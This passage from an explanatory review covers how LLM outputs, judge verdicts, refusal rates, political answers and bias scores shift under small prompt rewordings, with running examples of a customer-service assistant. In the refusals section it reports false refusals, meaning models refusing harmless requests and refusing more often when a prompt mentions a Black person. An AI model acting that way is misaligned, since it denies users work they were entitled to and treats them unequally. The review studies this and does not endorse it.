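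Besides paraphrasing the prompt, some variants added irrelevant background such as historical trivia, and others introduced vague terms such as "roughly", which can change what counts as a good answer. The results therefore mix sensitivity to wording with sensitivity to missing or distracting information.

Xie and colleagues then built an agent that rewrites instructions using technical terms and explicit directions. It might turn "fix the code" into a request to debug the implementation against syntax standards. On code generation, this reduced the variation between versions by 40.7% without lowering the average grade. The agent may work mainly because its rewrites specify more, since stated requirements also varied less than unstated ones in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

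### One separator character

Su and colleagues changed only the single character between few-shot examples, trying 30 separators that included commas, hash signs and line breaks. Their main results cover Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, and they also tested GPT-4o. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, the spread in scores was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. It was still 16.1 points for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers could put any of the three smaller models first by choosing the separator.

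GPT-4o had the widest spread, 45.6 points, scoring 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?". Its average over all 30 separators was 69.3%, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores. The spread therefore comes more from one separator, which few developers would choose, than from a general weakness with unfamiliar ones. A maintainer would learn more from the full list of scores than from the spread alone.

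MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance would produce a spread of less than 2 points here. Results are less clear on ARC-Challenge, a science test with 1,172 questions, where the spread was 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.6 for Llama-3.1-70B. Thirty equally good separators could differ that much by chance, even after accounting for their being tested on the same questions. The same models can therefore be very sensitive to the separator on one test and show no clear sensitivity on another.

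To study the cause, Su and colleagues had models look up an entry in a list of examples. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. A line break raised the model's attention to the correct entry by 25% compared with a space. Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, so a poor separator may make the relevant example harder to find.

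The simplest remedy was to name the separator in the prompt. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's average on a test of common sense from 29.9% to 57.8%. The paper describes this as greater robustness, although a higher average doesn't show that scores varied less between separators. A line break was a good default separator across the three model families. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on data with randomly varied separators did not help, possibly because the training data contained no few-shot examples.

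### Tests on newer models

Researchers disagree about whether better models are less sensitive. According to *PromptResponse*, He and colleagues found in 2024 that format affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5, and that no single format was best everywhere. The separator results for GPT-4o suggest otherwise about sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues tested the question on newer models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and several open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families.

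They applied four kinds of change to the prompts for six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes included typos, deleted words and stray spaces. Padding put five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added text included a persona or an emotional appeal. The fourth kind was paraphrasing by GPT-4o. For each kind, the table gives the largest drop in average accuracy from the original prompt, in percentage points, when prompts had no few-shot examples.

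| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of about 21%, comes from testing the smallest Llama model with quotation marks around the prompt. The model's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, roughly the same as guessing.

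Every model performed worse after word-level changes, but the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of containing a typo, which is far more damage than a maintainer would do by tidying a prompt. In an earlier clinical test that Alkaeed describes, GPT-4's score stayed the same after three character-level errors. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy on two of the open models fell further as they added more typos.

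Padding is closer to an ordinary change of layout, and it changed the two commercial models' scores much less than the open models' scores. The gap between the best and worst padding was 3.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.6 for GPT-5. Both figures come from scores averaged over six benchmarks, so larger shifts on individual benchmarks may have canceled out.

GPT-5 scored 74.0% on the original prompts and between 73.2% and 74.8% with padding. It scored between 68.3% and 70.3% with all three kinds of paraphrase, with personas, with emotional appeals, and even with extra spaces around punctuation. Such different changes would not normally have such similar effects. The pattern could come from a difference between two batches of runs, which can't be ruled out because the study ran each prompt only once.

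The study also measures something that the spread misses. Let $q_i$ be the share of prompt variants under which the model answers item $i$ correctly. The variance in right and wrong answers then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_i(q_i) + \mathrm{Mean}_i\big[q_i(1-q_i)\big].$$

The first part reflects differences in difficulty between items. The second reflects individual items flipping between right and wrong, and Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the second part's share of the total. Suppose a model sorts 100 customer messages, getting 70 right under every layout, 10 under none and 20 under exactly half of the layouts. The total variance is 0.16 and the flips contribute 0.05, so brittleness is 31%. Every layout could still score exactly 80%, with different messages failing each time, so the spread would be zero even though the results for 20 messages depended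 on the layout.

By this measure, prompt changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because they include any variation between runs, and they would probably be lower with gentler changes. A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though a swap between two closely matched models is enough to alter the ranking.

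Tasks with longer answers can fail in other ways. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes to the prompt caused near-total failure because models copied the changes into their code. One model split a variable name in two, as the altered prompt had split its words, so the program no longer ran. Eva's replies don't have to run as code, but a model that writes database queries or fills in forms could have the same problem.

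Reasoning before answering seems to help only a little. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked through each question step by step, the average drop from three word-level changes shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) also uses eight models and questions from the American law school admission test to examine whether reasoning models are sensitive to their prompts. But one of its three prompts includes an expert persona and a prescribed method of reasoning that the minimal prompt lacks, so the study partly compares prompting strategies rather than prompts with the same meaning.

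Among the studies that try to hold meaning constant, only Brittlebench includes GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, and none includes GPT-6 Astra, so there is little evidence on current models with full reasoning. For short classification tasks, a team's own test can be inexpensive. Sclar and colleagues spent less than $10 per task on average to search 320 formats with GPT-3.5.

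## Separating real instability from scoring error

A large spread in scores between prompts can come from the model or from the scoring method. Suppose Acme's topic sorter receives a message about scooters, and the test expects the answer "two-wheeler". With one layout the model replies "two-wheeler", and with another it replies "This is about a two-wheeler policy". Both replies are correct, but a script that requires an exact match fails the second. If the second layout usually produces full sentences, its score will drop sharply even though the model sorts messages just as accurately.

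### Scoring the same models in two ways

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that errors of this kind explain much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels and requested answer format. They set the models to always output the most probable next token, which removes most of the random variation between runs.

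For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method in the study was log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as the answer, regardless of what the model would write. This can go wrong when the template asks for a sentence, as one of the 12 did with "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction gives most of its probability to "I" as the next word, so the probabilities of the letters in that position may be a poor guide to its choice. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the conventional method counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned half marks if the reference answer was "50 years".

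The researchers then scored the models' written answers with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question and decided whether each reply matched the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, the science test, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The low end equals the score expected from guessing among four options. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005 and the average accuracy was 90%.

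The judge also made rankings more consistent. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order under both templates. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation to 0.8. The first three rows cover the four open models, and the last covers all seven models.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
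| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, switching templates still often changed the ranking of the four open models. Including the commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because those models scored well above the open ones. The MATH result shows that a script can be as reliable as a judge. Its scorer simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the reference answer, so correct answers written in different forms were accepted.

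The judge can add variation of its own. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, most results barely changed, but the standard deviation for Gemini's own answers fell from 0.020 to 0.005.

Rescoring also reduced the standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 0.141 to 0.018. The FormatSpread results relied on the same generation of models and, for LLaMA-2, on comparing the probabilities of answers, so some of that spread may have been scoring error, although Hua and colleagues did not rescore that experiment.

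Log-likelihood scoring can also understate sensitivity. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, then scored them both by log-likelihood and by how much their written answers overlapped with the reference. For all four models, the gap between the best and worst templates was smaller with log-likelihood. Sadrieh's explanation is that the correct option only has to stay slightly more probable than the others, even if what the model would actually write changes a great deal. Because log-likelihood scoring can distort results in either direction, a team can't correct for it without looking at the replies.

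### Flips behind a stable average

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct, but their own human check suggests a larger effect on individual questions. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Rigid scoring can't explain the changes in correctness on the other questions, because people judged the answers. On MATH, the templates also contained different few-shot examples, so the changes there don't come from wording alone.

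A very stable average is compatible with these flips. On ARC-Challenge, the study's measure of agreement between templates, Fleiss' kappa, was 0.77. This serves as an estimate of $\rho$, the correlation between two templates' results on the same question. If Gemma-2-9B answered all 1,172 test questions with 90% accuracy, 12 equally good templates would have a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1172}} \times \sqrt{1-0.77} \approx 0.004.$$

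The judge found 0.005. Flips that cancel out are enough to account for almost all of the variation that remained.

The kappa values also allow a comparison with Brittlebench. With 12 templates, the share of variance that comes from flips is $\frac{11}{12}(1-\kappa)$, which is between 19% and 30% on each of the six benchmarks. Brittlebench found larger shares for most open models, but it used harsher changes such as typos. The item-level results of the two studies are fairly close, even though their main conclusions are opposite.

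Sadrieh's thesis asks whether flips happen because some templates are worse in general or because particular templates fail on particular examples. It compares two spans. The local span takes the best score minus the worst for each example separately, then averages over examples. The global span averages each template's scores first, then subtracts the worst average from the best. The interaction fraction is

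$$1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}.$$

Suppose a team tests two layouts on 100 customer messages, and the model gets 15 messages right only with layout A and 5 right only with layout B. The local span is 20 points because the results for 20 messages depend on the layout. The global span is 10 points, so the interaction fraction is 50%. Switching from layout B to layout A would fix 15 messages and break 5.

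The interaction fraction averaged 54% across 11 test datasets. It exceeded 70% on two of the harder kinds of task, logical inference and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, because a few templates did badly on nearly everything, and a maintainer can avoid those templates. When the interaction fraction is high, no single template will help every input.

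The 54% figure has several caveats. It describes small models that Sadrieh had fine-tuned, and it was lower in the larger ones, falling from 66% in the smaller Qwen model to 41% in the larger. One stray answer among 15 templates also widens the local span as much as an even split would. The main scorer measured text overlap, which can penalize a correct answer that is worded differently, although the models kept to the expected format in the outputs that Sadrieh read by hand.

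A model can also be consistently wrong. A question that it gets wrong every time counts as perfect agreement, both in the human check and in a simple count of flips. To address this, Sadrieh also reports variation separately for examples that the model gets right under at least one template.

### When the form of the answer matters

Hua and colleagues treat a correct answer in the wrong form as a success that the scorer missed. That is reasonable for measuring what a model knows, but not always for testing an application. If Acme's software looks for exactly "two-wheeler" to route a message, even a sensible full sentence will break it. The scorer should accept the same answers as whatever will use the output. A lenient judge suits Eva's replies, since people read them, but tests of the topic sorter should run the same parsing code as the live application.

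It helps to record separately whether the software could read each reply and whether the reply's content was right. A team that sees only a combined score can't tell whether to fix the format instructions or the task instructions.

A small 2026 workshop study, *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, shows that format compliance can fall sharply when instructions leave the format implicit. Zhu asked models for a reply in three sections, which later software would need. LLM judges recorded a missing structure in 8 of 48 cases with explicit instructions and 34 of 48 with implicit ones, and the average total score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. The implicit prompts also gave the model less information, so the study doesn't test rewording alone. The 48 verdicts per condition probably cover only 24 different outputs, because three models each judged eight outputs from each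 of the other two.

Some of those failures may have been scoring errors. Zhu took eight saved Gemini outputs from the implicit condition and had ChatGPT score them again with revised judge prompts. With the original judge prompt, ChatGPT had marked all eight as having the wrong structure, and their average score was 0. With the first revision, it marked none as having the wrong structure and the average was 8. With the second, the average was 10. If the original judge prompt also produced the main results, as seems likely, these eight verdicts are among the 34 failures.

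The scores alone aren't enough to determine which version of the judge was right, but a script that checks for three section headings would probably have been. Zhu recommends fixing the version of the judge's prompt and never pooling scores from different versions. When a team has to change the judge, it can rescore its saved outputs with the new version to keep old and new results comparable.

### How much judges depend on wording

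Eight outputs and one judge can't show how common this problem is. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 human-labeled items. The judges decided whether a statement was true, which of two passages was more relevant to a query, which of two replies was better, and how coherent a summary was on a scale from 1 to 5. Each item had two instructions intended to mean the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

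They also ran each instruction twice. A judge can disagree with itself even when nothing has changed, so the cost of rewording is

$$\Delta = \text{agreement across two wordings} - \text{agreement on the same wording}.$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded. Averaged over the judges that were consistent enough on repeated prompts, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance. The researchers considered drops under 2 points unimportant, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, and once the analysis allowed for this, only the drops in agreement on coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded the threshold.

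Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers counted 4 and 5 as "high" and everything else as "low", the loss shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4. A judge choosing among five ratings has more chances to change its answer than one that answers yes or no, and most disagreements were by a single point on the scale. For upkeep, this favors requirements that an output either meets or doesn't, such as "the reply makes no promise of payment", over a general rating of quality.

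A judge's noise can hide its sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program that sent the items in batches of 50 and gave no control over the model's randomness. The judge's self-agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, so rewording had less agreement left to remove, and the apparent effect of rewording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4. Anyone who saw only the 12.4-point figure might think the judge had become more reliable. The same would happen with Eva, because a model whose answers vary at random between runs can seem less sensitive to its prompt than a steadier one.

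These findings don't contradict Hua's, because comparing a reply with a reference answer is easier than rating coherence or checking a fact without one. Most of Eva's requirements have no reference answer, so their judges are closer to those in JudgeSense. Even with a fixed judge prompt, the pass rate depends partly on how the team worded that prompt, so a change from 90% to 85% is more informative than either figure alone.

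JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models, and neither people nor an independent model checked that each pair of instructions asks for the same judgment. An earlier version was withdrawn partly because one of its templates reversed the meaning of yes and no. A judge that answered both questions consistently would have been counted as inconsistent, which made every judge look more sensitive than it was.

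### Why equivalent prompts give different answers

The flips that people confirmed need an explanation other than scoring error, and part of it lies in how models choose their output. Let $m$ be the correct answer's lead over its closest rival, measured in log probability, and $\delta$ the change in that lead when the prompt is reworded. If the model always picks the most probable answer, a right answer becomes wrong when $m + \delta < 0$. Questions with a small lead flip easily, which would fit the high rate of flips on GPQA Diamond. Researchers know far less about why rewording that makes no difference to a human reader can produce a large $\delta$.

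Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to limit the size of the shift mathematically. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the model's internal states at some layer for two equivalent prompts, with $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the next token $y$. If the model behaves almost like a straight line near $h_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

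$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top \Delta h.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can't be larger in size than

$$\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert.$$

The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the internal state, and the second measures how far apart the two prompts are inside the model. If their product were close to zero, rewording the prompt would barely change the output. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first factor shrank in later layers, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the product grew with it.

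Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they tested drew pictures of the same class together. This contrast is weaker than it looks, partly because they measured the distances on different scales. They scaled each of the classifier's internal states to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. They reported a distance of 70 for the language model, so they can't have scaled its states this way, and those states may just have grown longer from layer to layer. The straight-line approximation is also least reliable when the states are far apart, and the actual shift can be small even when its upper limit is high.

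Their intervention is better evidence, because forcing the two internal states to be equal at one layer consistently reduced sensitivity. Differences at that layer therefore affect the output, although the experiment doesn't explain how they arise. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the analysis covers only the next token, not a whole reply.

Typos moved the internal state further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and replacing words with synonyms moved it least. Liu and Chu suggest this is because a typo splits a word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the token sequence intact. Their explanation is plausible and fits the damage from word-level changes in Brittlebench, but they did not test it separately.

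Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at combinations of words in the input. They mask different words and record $v$, the log odds of the correct answer. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

$$I_{\{a,b\}} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither}),$$

which is the effect that the words have together beyond their separate effects. Larger combinations follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting.

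In the paper's example, the question is which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turned the model's right answer into a wrong one. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which had supported the right answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

The researchers found similar changes across several open models. When two templates led to different answers, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7% kept a similar effect. Even when the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half. An unchanged answer may therefore be easier to flip with a further edit than it looks, but the study didn't test whether such answers flip more often later.

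The method describes the change in detail but doesn't establish its cause. The interactions always add up exactly to the model's output, whatever the model does internally, so a good fit doesn't prove that the model computes with them. Interactions among larger combinations of words were the least stable, which may be partly due to how they are calculated. Calculating the interaction of eight words involves adding and subtracting 256 outputs, so small shifts in those outputs can add up to a large shift in the result.

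Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity in instruction-tuned models, larger models, and dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Adding few-shot examples also reduced sensitivity, usually most between none and one, and is the only one of these four factors that a prompt's maintainer can change without replacing the model. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive. The researchers attribute this to small prompt changes sending the input through different parts of the model, but this is a conjecture. The effect of size is also unsettled, since three Qwen3 judges with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement with size in JudgeSense.

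### Diagnosing a drop in score

Suppose the topic sorter gets 83 of 100 messages right with its old layout and 74 with a new one. The team should start by reading the failures, which it can do only if it saved the replies along with the scores. In this example, 15 messages fail only with the new layout, and in seven of them the model names the right topic but does so in a full sentence.

Next, the team picks a scoring method that accepts such sentences and compares some of its results with a person's. They then use it to rescore all the saved replies from both layouts, since rescoring only the new layout's failures would be unfair to the old one. Suppose the new layout's score rises to 81 and the old one's stays at 83. If the routing software can't read full sentences, those seven replies are still failures, but the remedy is a clearer format instruction or a more tolerant parser.

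The last step is to count flips, which are messages that are right in one run and wrong in the other. The remaining gap of 2 points comes from eight messages that are right only with the old layout and six that are right only with the new one. The team also runs the old prompt again unchanged. If only three messages flip between the identical runs, most of the 14 flips probably come from the layout, and those 14 messages are the ones to read before choosing a layout.

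## Testing refusals, values and bias under rewording

The topic sorter is easy to score because each message has one right topic. Most of Eva's other duties, such as refusing to promise a payout, answering ordinary questions about claims, and treating all customers alike, have no single right answer. An edit that changes how often a model picks the right topic could also change how often it refuses or what opinions it expresses, and an accuracy test wouldn't detect that. The studies below examine ordinary changes of wording and layout, not attempts to defeat a model's safeguards.

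### Aligning a base model with a prompt alone

To see how much of this behavior a prompt can control, researchers can start with a model that has almost none of it. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant, so it may respond to a question by repeating it or writing more questions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces a prompt for such models called URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three fixed examples. In one, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole some money, and the sample reply comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and makes constructive suggestions.

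The researchers gave the models 800 ordinary instructions and 200 designed to provoke harmful replies, and had GPT-4 or ChatGPT score the results from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 for safety with a plain template and 4.29 with URIAL. With eight examples, including a second one on safety, it reached 4.97, close to the official chat version's 5.00, but its other scores fell slightly. Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63 over all six criteria, ahead of its official instruction-tuned version at 4.44. Replacing the three examples with three others changed Mistral's average by only 0.01, but one alternative set is too few to estimate how much scores vary with the choice of examples.

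Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) later found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that URIAL's success depended on the test. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and each reply is scored out of 10. All nine base models they compared had lower average scores with URIAL than their instruction-tuned versions. The gap was only 0.09 for Llama-2-70B, but GPT-4's base model scored 6.50 and the finished GPT-4 scored 8.99. Much of the difference came from the follow-up questions, on which the base model scored 5.04. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups, and adding some raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the follow-up questions from 5.31 to 6.44.

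Part of URIAL's apparent effect also came from its generation settings. With those settings but no examples, a newer version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first question, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt. The examples made a clear difference, but the written rules did not. MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions, so these results don't contradict the large gain in safety that Lin and colleagues found. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier.

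### Refusals

Eva runs on a model whose provider has already trained it to refuse some requests. A common problem with such models is false refusal, or refusing something harmless. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 16 open models by asking them to judge texts as a person with a given identity would, for example whether a Muslim person would find a text offensive. The paper used nine prompt variants, combining three phrasings with three answer formats that ranged from an open reply to only a label.

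The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the identity in the prompt and then the prompt variant. But this ranking covers 16 models, several of which almost never refused, so it is a poor guide to the one model that a maintainer has to test. With open replies on the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 40%, compared with 17% and 13% averaged over all formats. If each format made up a third of the prompts, these two models hardly ever refused with the stricter formats.

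The paper reports that models tend to refuse more when the reply is open-ended, but its figures suggest the opposite for Llama-2. Llama-2-13B refused 74% of the time with open-ended replies and 87% overall, so it must have refused more often when the prompt required a label. A stricter output format could therefore raise or lower a model's refusal rate.

Larger effects appear when the wording changes what kind of help the user seems to want. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked the open model gpt-oss-120b to recommend doctors and other services in 100 American metropolitan areas. They ran nine phrasings three times each per area in August 2026. The model never refused when they asked it to list a few well-regarded options. When they asked which one it would pick for a family member, or trust most, it refused 64% to 84% of the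 time for doctors and nursing homes. A user might not notice the difference, but the phrasings are not exact paraphrases, because the second kind calls for a personal judgment.

A small clarification had a similar effect. To get the names of individual doctors, Ibrahim and Zaki added "individual doctors only, not practices" to the prompt. Refusals rose from 22 of 108 replies to between 61 and 68. Asking for a numbered list with each doctor's full name and practice got more names without the extra refusals. Maintainers often add clarifications like the first one and may not think to check refusals afterwards.

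For changes closer to pure paraphrase, the results vary by model. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on 200 requests after telling them that the user was a lawyer or worked for a supreme court. Rewording either introduction changed Llama's refusal count by one. Rewording raised Apertus's refusals from 34 to 57 for the lawyer introduction and from 29 to 55 for the court one. These increases, of 11.5 and 13 percentage points, are unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma refused 43 requests with one wording of the court introduction and 34 with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

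### Deciding what counts as a refusal

A refusal rate also depends on how researchers identify refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues searched for openings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Their list also includes "no,", which could begin a genuine answer when the reply is open-ended, and they did not check the results by hand. Searching for set phrases can also miss replies that fail to answer. When Ibrahim and Zaki tested the commercial model gpt-5.6-terra without web search, it rarely refused outright, but a third of its replies about doctors named no one.

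An LLM judge can read the whole reply but may still misclassify it without the right categories. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied what eight models do when a user disputes their answer. The models appeared to abandon their answers 0.9% of the time with one wording of the objection, and 25% to 30% of the time with three others that left out a request to reconsider. One of those three claimed that the model's friends disagreed. Models replied that they had no friends, and the grader counted this as giving up the answer. A second round of grading moved between 50% and 99% of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, into a separate category. Most of the effect of wording was therefore on how the models responded to the objection, not on whether they stood by their answers.

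Even a perfect count of refusals doesn't show which wording is better. Only 4% of the doctors that gpt-oss-120b named matched a clinician in the right city, and Ibrahim and Zaki found that these matches were coincidences. The wording with no refusals produced mostly useless names, and a refusal might have served the user better. For the same reason, Eva's tests need two sets of messages, one that Eva should refuse and one it should answer, with a separate failure rate for each.

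### Moral and political answers

Developers of an assistant for schools or news readers may require it not to take sides in politics. Researchers often test political views with the Political Compass Test, which asks whether a person agrees or disagrees with each of 62 statements and offers no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave this test to ten models available in January 2024, including two versions of GPT-4.

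When the researchers didn't insist on a choice, even the most compliant model gave a valid answer only 76% of the time. In a sample of the invalid replies, 63% argued both sides. Adding increasingly forceful instructions to choose made GPT-3.5 comply most of the time but had almost no effect on GPT-4. The researchers then tested the two most compliant models on ten paraphrases of the question, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral-7B gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

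These shifts moved GPT-3.5 further across the test's chart than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020, but both models stayed in its left-libertarian quarter. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test partly by citing Rozado's finding that the direction of a model's bias is consistent across questionnaires. A wording test could thus show which way a model leans without establishing how far. A maintainer may also learn little from it about models that decline to choose, since Röttger and colleagues had to leave those out of the paraphrase test.

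The format of the answer mattered about as much as the wording. Röttger and colleagues also asked for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance, and used GPT-4 to label whether each text agreed with the statement. Its labels matched human ones on 199 of 200 samples. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral-7B, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in free text. No statement changed in the other direction, which suggests that the format influenced whether the models agreed. Rewording the request for free text still produced contradictions on 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral-7B.

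People can test a model's consistency by asking whether it approves of an action and then whether it opposes it. A consistent model with a clear view says yes to one question and no to the other, but models too often give the same answer to both. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used 20 dilemmas, ten frontier models and 1.35 million trials to separately measure preferences for a verdict, for the word "yes" or "no", and for whichever option came first. Bias was widespread but took a different form in each model. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from surface features, while several of the newest models had a strong preference for one verdict that the usual comparison barely detected. Asking the models to reason first changed the pattern but didn't remove the bias.

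Surface edits may matter less when a dilemma comes as a full story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on everyday conflicts from an internet forum and found them fairly robust to small edits but highly sensitive to changes in point of view. Retelling a quarrel from another point of view can change a human reader's sympathies too, so this sensitivity isn't necessarily a flaw.

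The order of the options can also shift survey answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for the small model Phi-3-mini, which moved its average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to almost a whole point on a five-point scale. The researchers canceled out the effect by using each order for half the samples, and a maintainer could do the same. *IssueBench* (2025) offers a more realistic method for free text. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 writing requests based on real conversations, and counts a stance as bias only if the model expresses it consistently. A team could build a smaller version from its own customers' messages.

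### Social bias scores

Some questions in tests of social bias have a right answer. BBQ, a widely used test, includes questions that can't be answered from the short stories they accompany, such as which of two people committed a crime. The right answer is "unknown", and the bias score measures how often a model instead picks the person a stereotype would suggest. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (2024) ran BBQ on 12 models while varying the instructions, the few-shot examples and an added request to avoid bias. The models' rankings changed from prompt to prompt, and so did the apparent benefit of asking them to avoid bias.

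Some prompts that improved task performance also increased bias. A team that picks its template by accuracy alone could therefore choose a more biased one without knowing it. The models in this study are more than two years old, so the size of the effect on current models is uncertain.

False refusals can also be a form of bias. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that models refused, on average, 14.7% of prompts that mentioned a Black person and 4.3% of those that mentioned a man. The gap was concentrated in certain models and in the offensiveness task, so a test with another model or task might have missed it.

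### Rules in a system prompt

Other rules and pressure from customers can also weaken compliance with Eva's rules. Earlier experiments showed that models comply less when given long lists of instructions, and this also applies to rules that restrict what a model may do. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) added more and more "if this happens, do that" rules to the system prompt of a real adventure game. Models could follow a few of these, but compliance approached zero as the number grew, even though none of the rules conflicted. The real system prompts in the study had 5.1 such rules on average.

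Other rules interfere without contradicting each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) calls this a soft conflict and gives the example of separate limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words per sentence. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes a prompt with eight instructions in which GPT-5-mini followed the instruction to answer in the JSON data format and broke four others by doing so. A rewriting step that groups related instructions, merges duplicates and states which rule takes priority helped weaker models in particular. Stating the priority in Eva's prompt could settle the conflict between honesty and the word limit.

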